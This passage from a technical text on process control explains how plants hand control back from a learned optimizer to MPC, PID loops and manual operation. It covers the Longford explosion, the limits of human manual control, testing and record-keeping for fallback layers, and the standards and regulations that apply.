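**Changing gains on the way.** When to change a controller's gain depends on how the plant's response changes along the route. In the heated tank from the PID section, the response weakens as the flow returns from 40 to 100 L/min, so the controller gain should rise with the measured flow. If an operator restores the full gain first, the loop has almost no stability margin until the flow has risen. In the low-pressure column, steam regains its effect as the pressure rises, so the gain has to come down first. The unstable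 reactor is an exception, because its loop must keep a high gain until the temperature is below about 342 K, where a gain of 0.5 is enough.

### The order of moves and the product made on the way

In the low-pressure column, the optimizer has cut the reflux until the product only just meets its specification. If operators raise the pressure first, the separation gets harder and the product fails its specification at once. If they raise the reflux and steam first, they risk flooding the column, because vapour takes up about twice as much space at half the pressure. The safest route is to raise the reflux and steam a little, then the pressure a little, and repeat, while watching the pressure drop across the trays for signs of flooding.

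A slower ramp makes more off-spec product. The small reactor's 25-minute ramp makes 2,500 L of liquid at conversions between 13% and 50%, compared with about 500 L for a five-minute ramp. If the tank for off-spec material holds only 2,000 L, it will fill before the slow ramp is finished.

Polymer plants have the most practice with this trade-off. One reactor makes many grades of plastic, and operators regularly move it from one grade to the next, a procedure called a grade transition. The contents of a well-mixed vessel with a residence time τ follow a change in feed composition as a first-order loop with time constant τ follows its setpoint, so getting within 2% of the new grade takes 3.9 residence times. A common trick is to overshoot. If the feed composition moves 50% further than necessary, the contents reach the same point after

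τ ln(1.5 / (1.5 − 0.98)) = 1.06 τ

and operators then set the feed to its final value. With a four-hour residence time, the transition shrinks from about 16 hours to just over 4.

A plant returning to its base case can use the same overshoot, provided it goes in a safe direction. The small reactor can tolerate overly cold coolant for a while. But if the coolant stays above 303.2 K on the way down, no cool steady state exists, and the reactor heats up again and runs away. Planned grade transitions have an advantage over a step-down because operators know the starting point and have usually made the same change before.

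### Longford: when normal flow is the hazard

Restoring a flow to its normal value can itself be dangerous, as in the explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, in the Australian state of Victoria, on 25 September 1998. No learned optimizer was involved, and most of the affected plant ran on pneumatic instruments from 1969. The Royal Commission that investigated published its findings in *The Esso Longford gas plant accident* (Dawson, 1999). The account below draws on those findings as quoted in the Victorian Coroner's *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*, and on a 2018 article in Loss Prevention Bulletin by Bob Weiss, a technical expert to the Commission.

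The plant used a circulating oil to absorb heavier hydrocarbons from natural gas. Hot oil also kept several heat exchangers warm, including one called GP905, which normally ran at about 100°C. The pumps circulating the oil began to stop at 08:19, and by 08:30 the oil had stopped circulating. Cold liquid kept flowing through the other side of GP905. In simulations for the Commission, GP905 reached −48°C by 09:30, cold enough to make its carbon steel brittle.

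Ice formed on the equipment, and a neighbouring exchanger started to leak. The plant supervisor decided to shut the plant down, and by 11:14 no gas was entering, but the oil circuit was still under pressure. Around noon, the supervisors decided to restart the warm oil slowly, hoping to stop the leak. A pump seems to have started at 12:17. Eight minutes later GP905 broke open and released more than 20 tonnes of liquid and vapour, which soon caught fire. Two employees died and eight were injured. The damage cut off gas supplies for 9 to 19 days, according to Kenney, Boult and Pitblado in *Lessons for the Seveso Directive from Longford Australia*.

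The pressure inside GP905 was not enough to break it. The Commission concluded that the extra stress came from the temperature difference between the warming shell and the cold end section. It also found that the exchanger would probably not have failed if the pumps had restarted within a reasonable time. A restart early in the morning would have protected the exchanger, but the restart at noon destroyed it because the temperature of the steel had changed.

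The people on site did not know this. They saw the loss of hot oil as a production problem, although together they had more than 200 years of experience with the plant. An older instruction was for operators to isolate the cold liquid when the oil stopped. It included no reason, and it disappeared when Esso standardised its procedures.

An optimizer that saves energy can leave equipment colder or hotter than it has ever been. Running a column at lower pressure, for example, lowers the temperature at which its liquids boil. The return route therefore needs limits on the equipment as well as the process, including the lowest metal temperature at which each vessel may be under pressure and the largest temperature difference across it. These limits apply even to moves that look normal, such as reopening a steam valve to its usual position. Engineers also have to check that the instruments can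 read the unusual values. At Longford, the liquid level in one absorber column was above its instrument's range for more than five hours.

### Turning the route into a procedure

Procedural automation stores a sequence of operating steps in the control system. The International Society of Automation covers it for continuous plants in a series of technical reports known as ISA-106. In that approach, each step consists of a command, the action itself and a check that the action worked, and engineers decide step by step whether a person, the computer or both together should carry it out. For the low-pressure column, part of the return might look like this:

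| Command | Go on when | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Let each setpoint track its measurement and turn on the PID loops | Pressure and temperatures are steady for ten minutes | Reduce the feed |
| Raise reflux and steam by 2% | Purity is above specification and the pressure drop is normal | Undo the last step and wait |
| Raise the pressure setpoint by 0.02 bar | The cooling valve has closed a little and all vessels are within their temperature limits | Hold the pressure and call the engineer |
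| Repeat the last two steps up to the base-case pressure | Pressure, reflux and steam match the base case | Hold at the last good step |

The conditions for advancing to the next step matter more than the commands. A sequence that advances by the clock is open-loop and has the same weakness as the reactor's timetable. Every "otherwise" branch also needs a point where the plant can hold. The column can wait at almost any step, but the reactor must not stop above 342 K with a weak control loop, so its procedure should have no hold point there.

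### Who should run the ramp

If the optimizer is working properly and operators are removing it for maintenance, it can do most of the ramping itself. Engineers tighten its limits in small steps until the plant reaches the base case, where the lower control layers work best, and then transfer control to them. This works only if the policy's training covered the operating points along the way, and someone should monitor the optimizer throughout.

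If the optimizer fails, a stored sequence in the DCS should run the ramp by moving the setpoints of PID loops, since it does not depend on the optimizer's server. Linear MPC coordinates several variables well, but its model may be wrong early in the ramp, when the plant is furthest from the base case. An operator can judge things that no sensor measures, but is too slow for a reactor that leaves its certified set in 40 seconds. The sequence should start automatically where the plant is unstable, and wait for an operator's approval where the plant can be held at its present operating point.

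A stored sequence has to begin where the optimizer stopped, and the optimizer chooses that point. One remedy is to calculate routes in advance for a grid of operating points and let the optimizer run only near points that have a route, which reduces the savings. Another is to have a computer update the route every few minutes while the optimizer runs and store the latest valid one in the DCS. If the computer can't find a route from the optimizer's next operating point, the optimizer keeps the plant at its current point.

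## The last step, from PID to manual control

If the PID loops can't hold the plant, or a sensor or valve they need has failed, the last resort is manual control. Deviations then go uncorrected until the operator notices and acts. A person can run a plant this way if it returns to its operating point by itself or drifts away slowly, and if few valves need attention at once. The operator also needs time to think and measurements that clearly show the effect of each adjustment.

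### How fast a deviation grows

At an open-loop unstable point, a small deviation grows as e^(t/T), where T is the divergence time constant, one divided by the unstable eigenvalue. The deviation doubles in a time of

T ln 2 = 0.69 T

At 350 K, the reactor has an eigenvalue of +2.83 per minute, so T is 21 seconds and a deviation doubles about every 15 seconds. An error of 0.2 K, which an operator would take for noise, grows to 6.4 K after five doublings, or 74 seconds, and is then almost at the edge of the certified set. At the base case of 325 K, deviations halve about every 41 seconds without any operator action.

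Even the base case needs some protection in manual control, because an operator who leaves the coolant 3 K too warm will cause a runaway. A DCS limit of 302 K on the coolant temperature would prevent this.

Researchers have measured how unstable a system a person can control, mostly for aircraft and cars. Allen, Hogue and Parseghian, in *Control of Unstable Systems*, conclude from two decades of this work that inexperienced people can handle time constants above about 0.5 seconds and practised people above about 0.3 seconds, with a limit of about 0.2 seconds when using a steering wheel. Jex, McDonnell and Phatak (1966), in *A "Critical" Tracking Task for Manual Control Research*, had people stabilize a system that became steadily more unstable until they lost control, and found that the limit depends mainly on the person's time delay. Someone who corrects in proportion to the deviation they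 saw τ seconds ago can stabilize a simple unstable system only if its time constant is longer than τ. Morasso, Nomura and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilization of a Cart Inverted Pendulum*, put the delay in human sensory feedback at about 0.23 seconds, close to the measured limit.

The reactor's time constant is about 40 times the minimum for inexperienced people, but the people in these experiments watched one signal continuously with a hand on the control. Suppose an operator takes five seconds to read the temperature, decide and type a new coolant value, and does this every ten seconds. Each value then stays in force for ten seconds, which adds an average of five seconds of delay. The total delay of ten seconds exceeds the limit of about nine, beyond which no proportional gain can stabilize this reactor. Typing a value every five seconds would cut the delay to 7.5 seconds, but it would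 take 720 entries an hour, and dead time in the plant could use up the remaining margin. Operators at ENEOS used to make about four adjustments an hour.

Allen and colleagues also warn that the published limits are too optimistic when a change surprises the operator, who at first keeps controlling the system as before. In laboratory tests people take 0.5 to 3 seconds to notice a simple change, several seconds with more complicated systems, and possibly much longer without emergency training. A step-down at 350 K would be this kind of surprise, so engineers should plan for only one manual action there, a single large move such as setting the coolant to 285 K.

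### Measurements that mislead

A slow plant can still be hard to control by hand if its measurements first move the wrong way. The water level in a nuclear plant's steam generator, where heat from the reactor boils water, is a well-documented example. When an operator adds feedwater, the colder water makes the boiling mixture contract, so the level drops before it rises. If the operator responds to the drop by adding more water, the level later overshoots. The effect is largest at low power, when the feedwater is coldest.

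Thomas, Whaley and Federico (2012) report in *Operational Challenges To Feedwater / Steam Generator Water Level Control* that feedwater control contributed to nearly 40% of reactor trips in Westinghouse-designed plants from 1979 to 1985. Many of the feedwater trips happened under manual control, and low-power operation often took several operators. Plant owners considered better procedures, training and displays, but results would still have depended on the crew. The owners turned instead to improving the automatic controls, some of which had contributed to the problem by being too unstable to use.

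Arkansas Nuclear One unit 2 tripped 15 times in 1984, most often because of the steam generator level during start-up. According to *Trip reduction during reactor start-ups at Arkansas Nuclear One unit 2*, changes based on a human factors review eliminated the trips related to low-power feedwater control, although operators still controlled the feedwater by hand. This is one unit's experience, and Thomas and colleagues work for Westinghouse, which sells control systems. Still, the result suggests that people can control a confusing process if engineers adapt the equipment to them beforehand. Nobody will have done that work for an operating point that only an optimizer has used.

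### Which loops to release first

Switching every loop to manual at once would leave one operator to make all the corrections the loops were making. If an adjustment takes a minute, five loops that each need one every ten minutes take up half the operator's time, and ten loops take all of it. Operators should therefore switch loops to manual one at a time and stop when the plant is under control.

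In a cascade, operators switch the outer loop to manual first. If they put the column's composition controller in manual, they choose the temperature setpoint themselves, and the temperature and flow loops still correct disturbances. Setting a reflux flow every half hour is much easier than holding that flow steady by adjusting the valve.

For a vessel that fills or empties when its flows don't match, the time available is

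t = m H / d

where m is the distance to the limit as a fraction of the vessel's contents when full, H the time in which the normal flow would fill the vessel, and d the mismatch as a fraction of that flow. A large liquid drum with H of 30 minutes, 30% from its limit, gives the operator 90 minutes at a 10% mismatch. For gas pressure, m is a fraction of the present pressure and H is the time in which the normal flow replaces the gas in the vessel. With H of two minutes and a limit 10% away, the same mismatch leaves two minutes.

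| Order of release | Loops | What the operator then has to do |
|---|---|---|
| First | Composition loops and others that only write setpoints | Choose a setpoint for the loop below, perhaps every half hour |
| Next | Levels in large vessels; temperatures of large, stable tanks | Make small corrections, with an hour or more before a limit |
| Late, after cutting the feed | Levels in small vessels; stable temperatures that change within minutes | Watch one or two loops and little else |
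| Never while the plant is running | Flows, gas pressures, temperatures of unstable reactors | Nothing, because a person is too slow |

Some loops need to go to manual earlier than the table suggests. A loop with a failed sensor must leave automatic at once, which on an unstable reactor means making the fixed safe move. A loop that is causing an oscillation should also go early if the plant is stable without it. With the standard tuning, the heated tank's PI loop becomes unstable below 39% of design flow, but the tank alone is stable at any flow. Manual control is therefore better than PID at 30% flow, because an operator can switch the loop off and set the heater to 30% of its design power to get the same temperature.

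Putting one loop in manual can also upset another. In the distillation column with a relative gain of 35, putting the bottom-purity loop in manual makes the steady-state effect of reflux on top purity 35 times as strong. If the top loop was tuned with the bottom loop running, its controller gain may then be far too high. Operators should either lower the other loop's gain before putting one loop of such a pair in manual, or put both in manual.

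### Operators after long automatic running

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why automation makes manual control harder. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to take over when something goes wrong, which is when control is most difficult. Meanwhile, the operator's manual skill fades. An experienced operator can move a process to a new value with a few smooth actions, but after years of only monitoring may make it oscillate, as an inexperienced operator does.

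An operator taking over also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has no time to do this. Automatic loops can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until they run out of range.

Later experiments have measured how fast such skills fade. Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, trained 240 engineering students for two hours to start up a simulated waste-water plant by hand. Two weeks later, the students repeated the start-up without help. In between, some had practised it four times with the manual, which took about 30 minutes in total. The table gives the average output of purified gas in litres.

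| Start-up task | No refresher: after training, then two weeks later | Practice refresher: after training, then two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence of 13 steps | 337, then 83 | 329, then 207 |
| Final steps depend on a temperature | 396, then 19 | 378, then 106 |
| Second sequence to run in parallel | 490, then 44 | 435, then 294 |

These figures overstate the loss, because the first number is each student's best of four attempts and the second is a single attempt. Comparing the groups two weeks after training is fairer. At that point, the students who had practised made 2.5 to 7 times as much gas as those who had not. The students were novices, so an operator with years of manual experience would probably forget more slowly. Students did worst, with or without practice, on the task whose final steps depend on a temperature. That task is the most like a step-down, where the right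 move depends on the plant's state.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, tested how people take over when automatic controls fail. Their 92 participants, mostly chemical engineering students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. In one scenario they had to switch a nitrogen valve to manual and find the opening that restored a tank's pressure. In the hardest, they had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms, until a field operator could repair the cooling. One group had a system that filtered out less important alarms. Fewer people in this group let the reactor reach its highest temperature alarm in the hardest scenario, but the filter made no clear difference to the failure rate in scenarios with few alarms. A failed link that sheds 20 loops at once could cause a similar flood of alarms.

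Good advice may not solve the problem either. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) tested 47 people on the same simulated plant and gave about half of them recommendations that included valve settings calculated by reinforcement learning. The group with recommendations reacted and recovered faster and followed the procedures more accurately, but it scored lower on situational awareness and overall performance, and the plant ended up in nearly the same condition in both groups. Advice from a learned system that had just failed would be even less useful.

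None of these experiments put experienced operators in charge of a plant at an operating point that an optimizer had chosen. They support Bainbridge's claim that manual skill fades, but they can't show how often a real crew would fail.

### An intermediate layer or a direct trip

One response to the weakness of manual control is to keep an automatic layer between the optimizer and the operator. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for this from a simulated air traffic control task. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict between aircraft, people who had worked with less automation resolved it faster than those who had worked with more. But the faster group had used the simpler automation all along. PID loops that take over only after the optimizer fails give operators more time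 but do not keep them in practice beforehand.

The benefit may also be smaller for professionals. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested expert operators on realistic tasks in a full-scope nuclear simulator. Earlier studies had led them to expect that more automation would help in routine work and hurt when the automation failed, but they did not find that trade-off.

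The opposing view is that every extra layer gives operators another mode to understand, and that tripping the plant to a safe state is simpler. Kluge, Nazir and Manca (2014), in *Advanced Applications in Process Control and Training Needs*, argue that MPC and real-time optimization demand more understanding from operators, who must follow many coupled variables and judge the controller's proposals. They cite an estimate that up to 60% of automatic loops worldwide perform poorly because operators don't understand or handle them well. However, they recommend more hands-on training and don't propose removing layers.

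A trip is the same action every time and works without information about the optimizer's operating point. But it forces a restart, and operators at the Arkansas plant lost control of the water level most often during start-up. A plant that trips whenever its optimizer fails will need more start-ups, and so more of the manual work that operators find hardest.

A rough cost comparison can help engineers choose. Let Ct be the cost of a trip, Cs the cost of holding the plant by hand, Cf the extra cost if the attempt fails, and p the probability that it does. Holding by hand is cheaper if

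p < (Ct − Cs) / Cf

Suppose a trip costs $100,000 and holding the process by hand costs $10,000. If a failed attempt only leads to a later trip, at an extra cost of $120,000, holding by hand is worth trying unless it fails more than 75% of the time. If a failure would destroy a reactor worth $10 million, the chance of failure must be below 0.9%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 330 successful takeovers without a failure, far more than any plant is likely to have on record.

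Bainbridge's advice on shutdown depends mainly on how quickly a failure develops. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, it should be automatic. Failures that develop within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and if engineers can't provide one and failure would be unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. In somewhat slower failures, highly practised manual responses can gain time. An operator can handle the shutdown if there are several minutes to work out what is happening.

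By that standard, the small reactor at 350 K should skip manual mode and go straight from its temperature loop to the fixed coolant setting. The low-pressure column can go to manual one loop at a time, starting with composition, as long as its flow and pressure loops stay on.

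## Testing the lower layers and keeping them ready

A fallback layer that worked when engineers commissioned it can fail years later because the plant has changed and nobody has used the layer since. Operators cannot see this problem on their screens while the optimizer runs well.

### How unused layers decay

Equipment ages whichever controller runs the plant. Suppose deposits on the small reactor's cooling jacket gradually reduce its heat transfer. The optimizer compensates with colder coolant and keeps the reactor at 350 K, but the lower layers become less able to take over.

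| Heat transfer | Coolant needed to hold 350 K | Lowest proportional gain that holds 350 K | Warmest coolant with a cool steady state |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first measured | 300.0 K | 1.14 | 303.2 K |
| 10% lower | 294.4 K | 1.37 | 299.7 K |
| 20% lower | 287.5 K | 1.67 | 295.6 K |

A temperature loop with a gain of 1.5 could hold the reactor at 350 K when the jacket was clean, but not after a 20% loss of heat transfer. Manual control fails after a smaller loss. The logbook still lists a coolant temperature of 300.3 K for the base case, but with 10% less heat transfer the reactor has no cool steady state at that coolant temperature. An operator who cools the reactor and then applies the logbook value will see it warm slowly and then run away.

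An MPC model goes out of date in the same way. Engineers can notice this from poor performance when the MPC is in control, but not when it is on standby. Maintenance can also leave PID tuning out of date. If a technician fits a valve with twice the capacity, the loop's gain doubles and a gain margin of 3 falls to 1.5, below the usual minimum.

Engineers normally update an old model with recent operating data, but those data are less useful when an optimizer has been running the plant, because it keeps the plant near a few operating points and may move the inputs very little. The standard error of an estimated gain is roughly σ/(s√n), where σ is the noise in the output, s is the spread of the input and n is the number of independent records. If the optimizer cuts the spread of the reflux flow to a fifth, engineers need 25 times as many records for the same precision.

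Feedback can also make the data misleading. Suppose the optimizer behaves near 350 K like a proportional controller with a gain of 3, so that every record satisfies Tc = 300 + 3(350 − T). An engineer who fits a line to a month of records will conclude that raising the coolant temperature by 1 K cools the reactor by 0.33 K. That number is the inverse of the controller's gain, while the reactor's own steady-state gain is −3.25.

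The switching logic can also develop hidden faults. Shed options, timeouts and stored ramp sequences are used only during a step-down, and someone who renames a measurement or changes a transmitter's range can break them without raising an alarm. If hidden faults occur at an average rate λ, the chance that an untested fallback contains one after time t is 1 − e^(−λt). At one hidden fault every five years, this is 18% after one year and 55% after four.

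### A test programme

*Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) gives a reason to spend much of the testing effort on the fallback. Aircraft designers develop each function to an assurance level, of which A is the strictest. If a complex primary function and its backup are independent enough, designers can build the primary to level A and the backup to level C. The paper suggests reversing those levels when the primary uses machine learning. In a plant, the strictest checks would then go to the PID loops, the MPC and the switching logic.

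The programme starts by mapping the conditions in which the optimizer runs the plant. Engineers sort its hourly operating records by temperature, pressure, flow, valve position, feed and weather. The most common conditions show where a step-down is most likely, and those with valves near their limits show where it will be hardest. A region that never appears in 1,000 independent hours could still occupy 0.3% of the optimizer's time, or 26 hours a year. Neighbouring hours resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger. Limiting the optimizer to the mapped region keeps it out of conditions the records missed.

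Engineers then use a dynamic simulator to check the four holding conditions for each fallback layer at each mapped point. They should copy the gains and limits from the running DCS, because the design documents may be out of date. Before anyone relies on the simulator, it should reproduce a recent disturbance at that point. They should also repeat each check with uncertain parameters at their worst plausible values, such as 20% less heat transfer for the reactor.

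The next tests are simulated step-downs. Some should start while the plant is still responding to a disturbance, since a real failure can happen then too. The faults should include a dead server, a frozen setpoint and a stuck thermometer. Testing every combination of ten operating points, three layers, five disturbances and six faults takes 900 runs. If each run covers two hours of plant time and the simulator is 100 times faster than the plant, they take 18 hours.

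The simulator should drive a copy of the real control hardware if possible. Nesti and colleagues advise designers to measure precisely the signal delays between a learned controller and its backup. For the reactor, the time from the fault to the fallback's first move must be well under 40 seconds.

In the wheeled-robot experiments, a switching rule that never failed in simulation failed repeatedly on the physical robot. Engineers should therefore also run supervised step-downs on the plant, with abort limits set beforehand, starting near the base case and moving towards the optimizer's point. A proportional loop with a gain of 1.5 on the reactor shows how an early test can prevent a later accident. The table gives the predicted behaviour of a small deviation under that loop.

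| Reactor temperature | Clean jacket | 20% less heat transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 340 K | Dies away at 1.29 per minute | Dies away at 0.77 per minute |
| 345 K | Dies away at 0.81 per minute | Dies away at 0.28 per minute |
| 350 K | Dies away at 0.38 per minute | Grows at 0.14 per minute |

If engineers expect 0.81 at 345 K and measure 0.28, they should stop at 345 K, where the loop still works, because it would lose control of the reactor at 350 K.

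The last step is to repeat the tests. If the fallback develops one hidden fault every five years and repairs are prompt, yearly tests leave it broken about 9% of the time on average. Monthly tests reduce that to less than 1%. These figures apply only to faults the test can find, so a monthly check of the switching logic doesn't replace a yearly step-down at the optimizer's operating point.

Whether retraining calls for new tests depends on the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues see an advantage in run-time assurance because engineers need not repeat the verification when the primary controller changes. That holds where a monitor keeps the plant inside the fallback's recoverable set, but without one a retrained policy may take the plant to states no test has covered. The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) similarly warns that continuous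 improvement of a model undermines earlier verification because the model's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. After each retraining, engineers can run the new policy in simulation, compare its map with the old policy's, and test only the new points.

Even with a monitor, the schedule still matters, because the recoverable set that engineers calculated goes out of date as the plant ages.

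### What to record

A result recorded only as "fallback test passed" is nearly useless a year later, because nobody can tell which conditions the test covered. A record for the small reactor might contain the following entries, whose results are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Operating point | 350 K, 0.5 mol/L, coolant at 300.0 K, normal feed |
| Optimizer version | Policy 14 |
| Fallback and its settings | Proportional loop, gain 3, setpoint 350 K, coolant limits 285 and 315 K |
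| Cause of the step-down | Engineers disconnected the optimizer's server; all sensors worked |
| Delay before the fallback's first move | 4 seconds |
| Largest deviation | 1.2 K; the simulator had predicted 0.9 K |
| Input range left at the worst moment | 11 K of coolant temperature |
| Operator actions | None |
| Changes that make the result invalid | Heat transfer down by 10%, new valve, different gains or limits, optimizer outside the mapped region |

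The file should also include aborted tests. It should record the simulator's prediction separately, because a growing gap between prediction and result is an early sign that the simulated tests no longer describe the plant.

### Planned handovers and shadow running

A planned handover gives the fallback control of the plant for a few hours while the optimizer is healthy. It tests the switching logic, the controller and the operators together, and the changed operating conditions provide fresh data for the MPC model. The main cost is lost savings. Daily alternation in the chiller trials lost about half the savings, but a plant needs handovers far less often. If the optimizer saves $1 million a year, a four-hour handover every week costs about $24,000 a year. If a trip costs $100,000, as in the earlier example, the handovers pay for themselves by preventing one trip every four years.

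A test handover should start at the optimizer's operating point. If operators first move the plant back to its base case, they test the fallback only where it was already likely to work. Operators who always test on quiet mornings also learn little about how the fallback performs on hot afternoons, so engineers should vary the time and weather once the easy cases have succeeded. Unstable units need more caution, because a failed handover there can cause the accident the test was meant to prevent.

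Shadow running tests the MPC while the optimizer stays in control, so the plant keeps the optimizer's savings. The MPC receives the live measurements and the optimizer's actual moves, predicts the outputs and calculates its own moves, but does not send them to the plant. Engineers compare its predictions with what happened. Shadow running can reveal a broken data link, a badly wrong model or an MPC that keeps calculating the largest move it can make.

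Checking the MPC's predictions while the optimizer controls the plant cannot show how the plant would respond to the MPC. The predictions can be good for a month, and the MPC can still lose control as soon as it takes over. Suppose a simple MPC has a model gain of 1 at a point where the true gain is 5. If the optimizer moves the input by only 0.1 at a time, each prediction is wrong by 0.4, which measurement noise of 0.5 would hide. If the MPC then takes over with the output 2 below its setpoint, and has no penalty on large moves, it raises the input by 2. The output rises by 10 and ends up 8 above the setpoint.

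A large prediction error can be harmless if it is constant, because bias correction removes it. Engineers should therefore compare predicted and actual changes over the next half hour or so.

The two methods work best together. Shadow running can continue all the time, and a rising prediction error is a reason to bring the next handover forward and to start it close to the base case. The handover is still worth doing when the predictions are good.

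### What official texts require

The main standards, laws and government guidance cover separation or backups, but none requires a plant to show that its backup works at the optimizer's operating point.

IEC 61511, the functional safety standard for process plants, covers the safety instrumented system. Its second edition, from 2016, requires engineers to keep the safety functions separate from any ordinary control system that does not itself meet the standard, so that the control system cannot compromise them. They must also test the safety functions periodically. Neither requirement covers a step-down between the optimizer, MPC and PID loops, because all three normally belong to the ordinary control system.

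*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) summarises a pattern for safety systems from the ISO/IEC technical report TR 5469, in which engineers build the backup with non-AI techniques and detection methods switch to it when conditions become unsafe. The paper's own framework has no such backup, on the grounds that its AI is independent of the safety function. The owner of a learned optimizer could make the same argument. According to Nemko, a certification company, TR 5469 gives guidance and imposes no mandatory requirements. A successor, TS 22440, is still in development, and ISO/IEC's schedule shows that the comment period for its part on examples of application closed in April 2026.

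The most direct advice comes from CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). The US cybersecurity agency published it on 3 December 2025 with Australian, Canadian, German, Dutch, New Zealand and British partners. The agencies tell operators of critical infrastructure to:

- provide failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control;
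- set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI performs poorly;
- add ways of bypassing or replacing the AI to their safety and incident procedures.

They also warn that staff may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. They want AI systems to fail without disrupting critical operations, which implies that the fallback must work from whatever state the AI leaves the plant in. Their guidance is voluntary, and its section on testing covers the AI system but gives no procedure for testing the fallback.

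The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its rule on backups is weak. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and redundancy "may include backup or fail-safe plans", which makes a backup one option among several. *Recital 75*, part of the Act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes a fail-safe plan as a mechanism for safely interrupting the AI system's operation, but in a plant that interruption is only the start of the step-down. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, advises providers to supply safe-failure mechanisms and tools for recovering data, models and the AI system. These help to restore the AI but not to run a reactor in the meantime.

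Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Article 15 will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as pressure equipment. The European Union cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Most systems on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their design changes significantly.

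Many learned optimizers may fall outside the article. Under the omnibus, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation is not a safety component, unless its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. The quality of the fallback could therefore affect an optimizer's legal status, although regulators have not yet applied this wording. If the records of step-downs at 350 K show that a PID loop reliably holds the reactor whenever the optimizer stops, the owner can argue that losing the optimizer endangers nobody.
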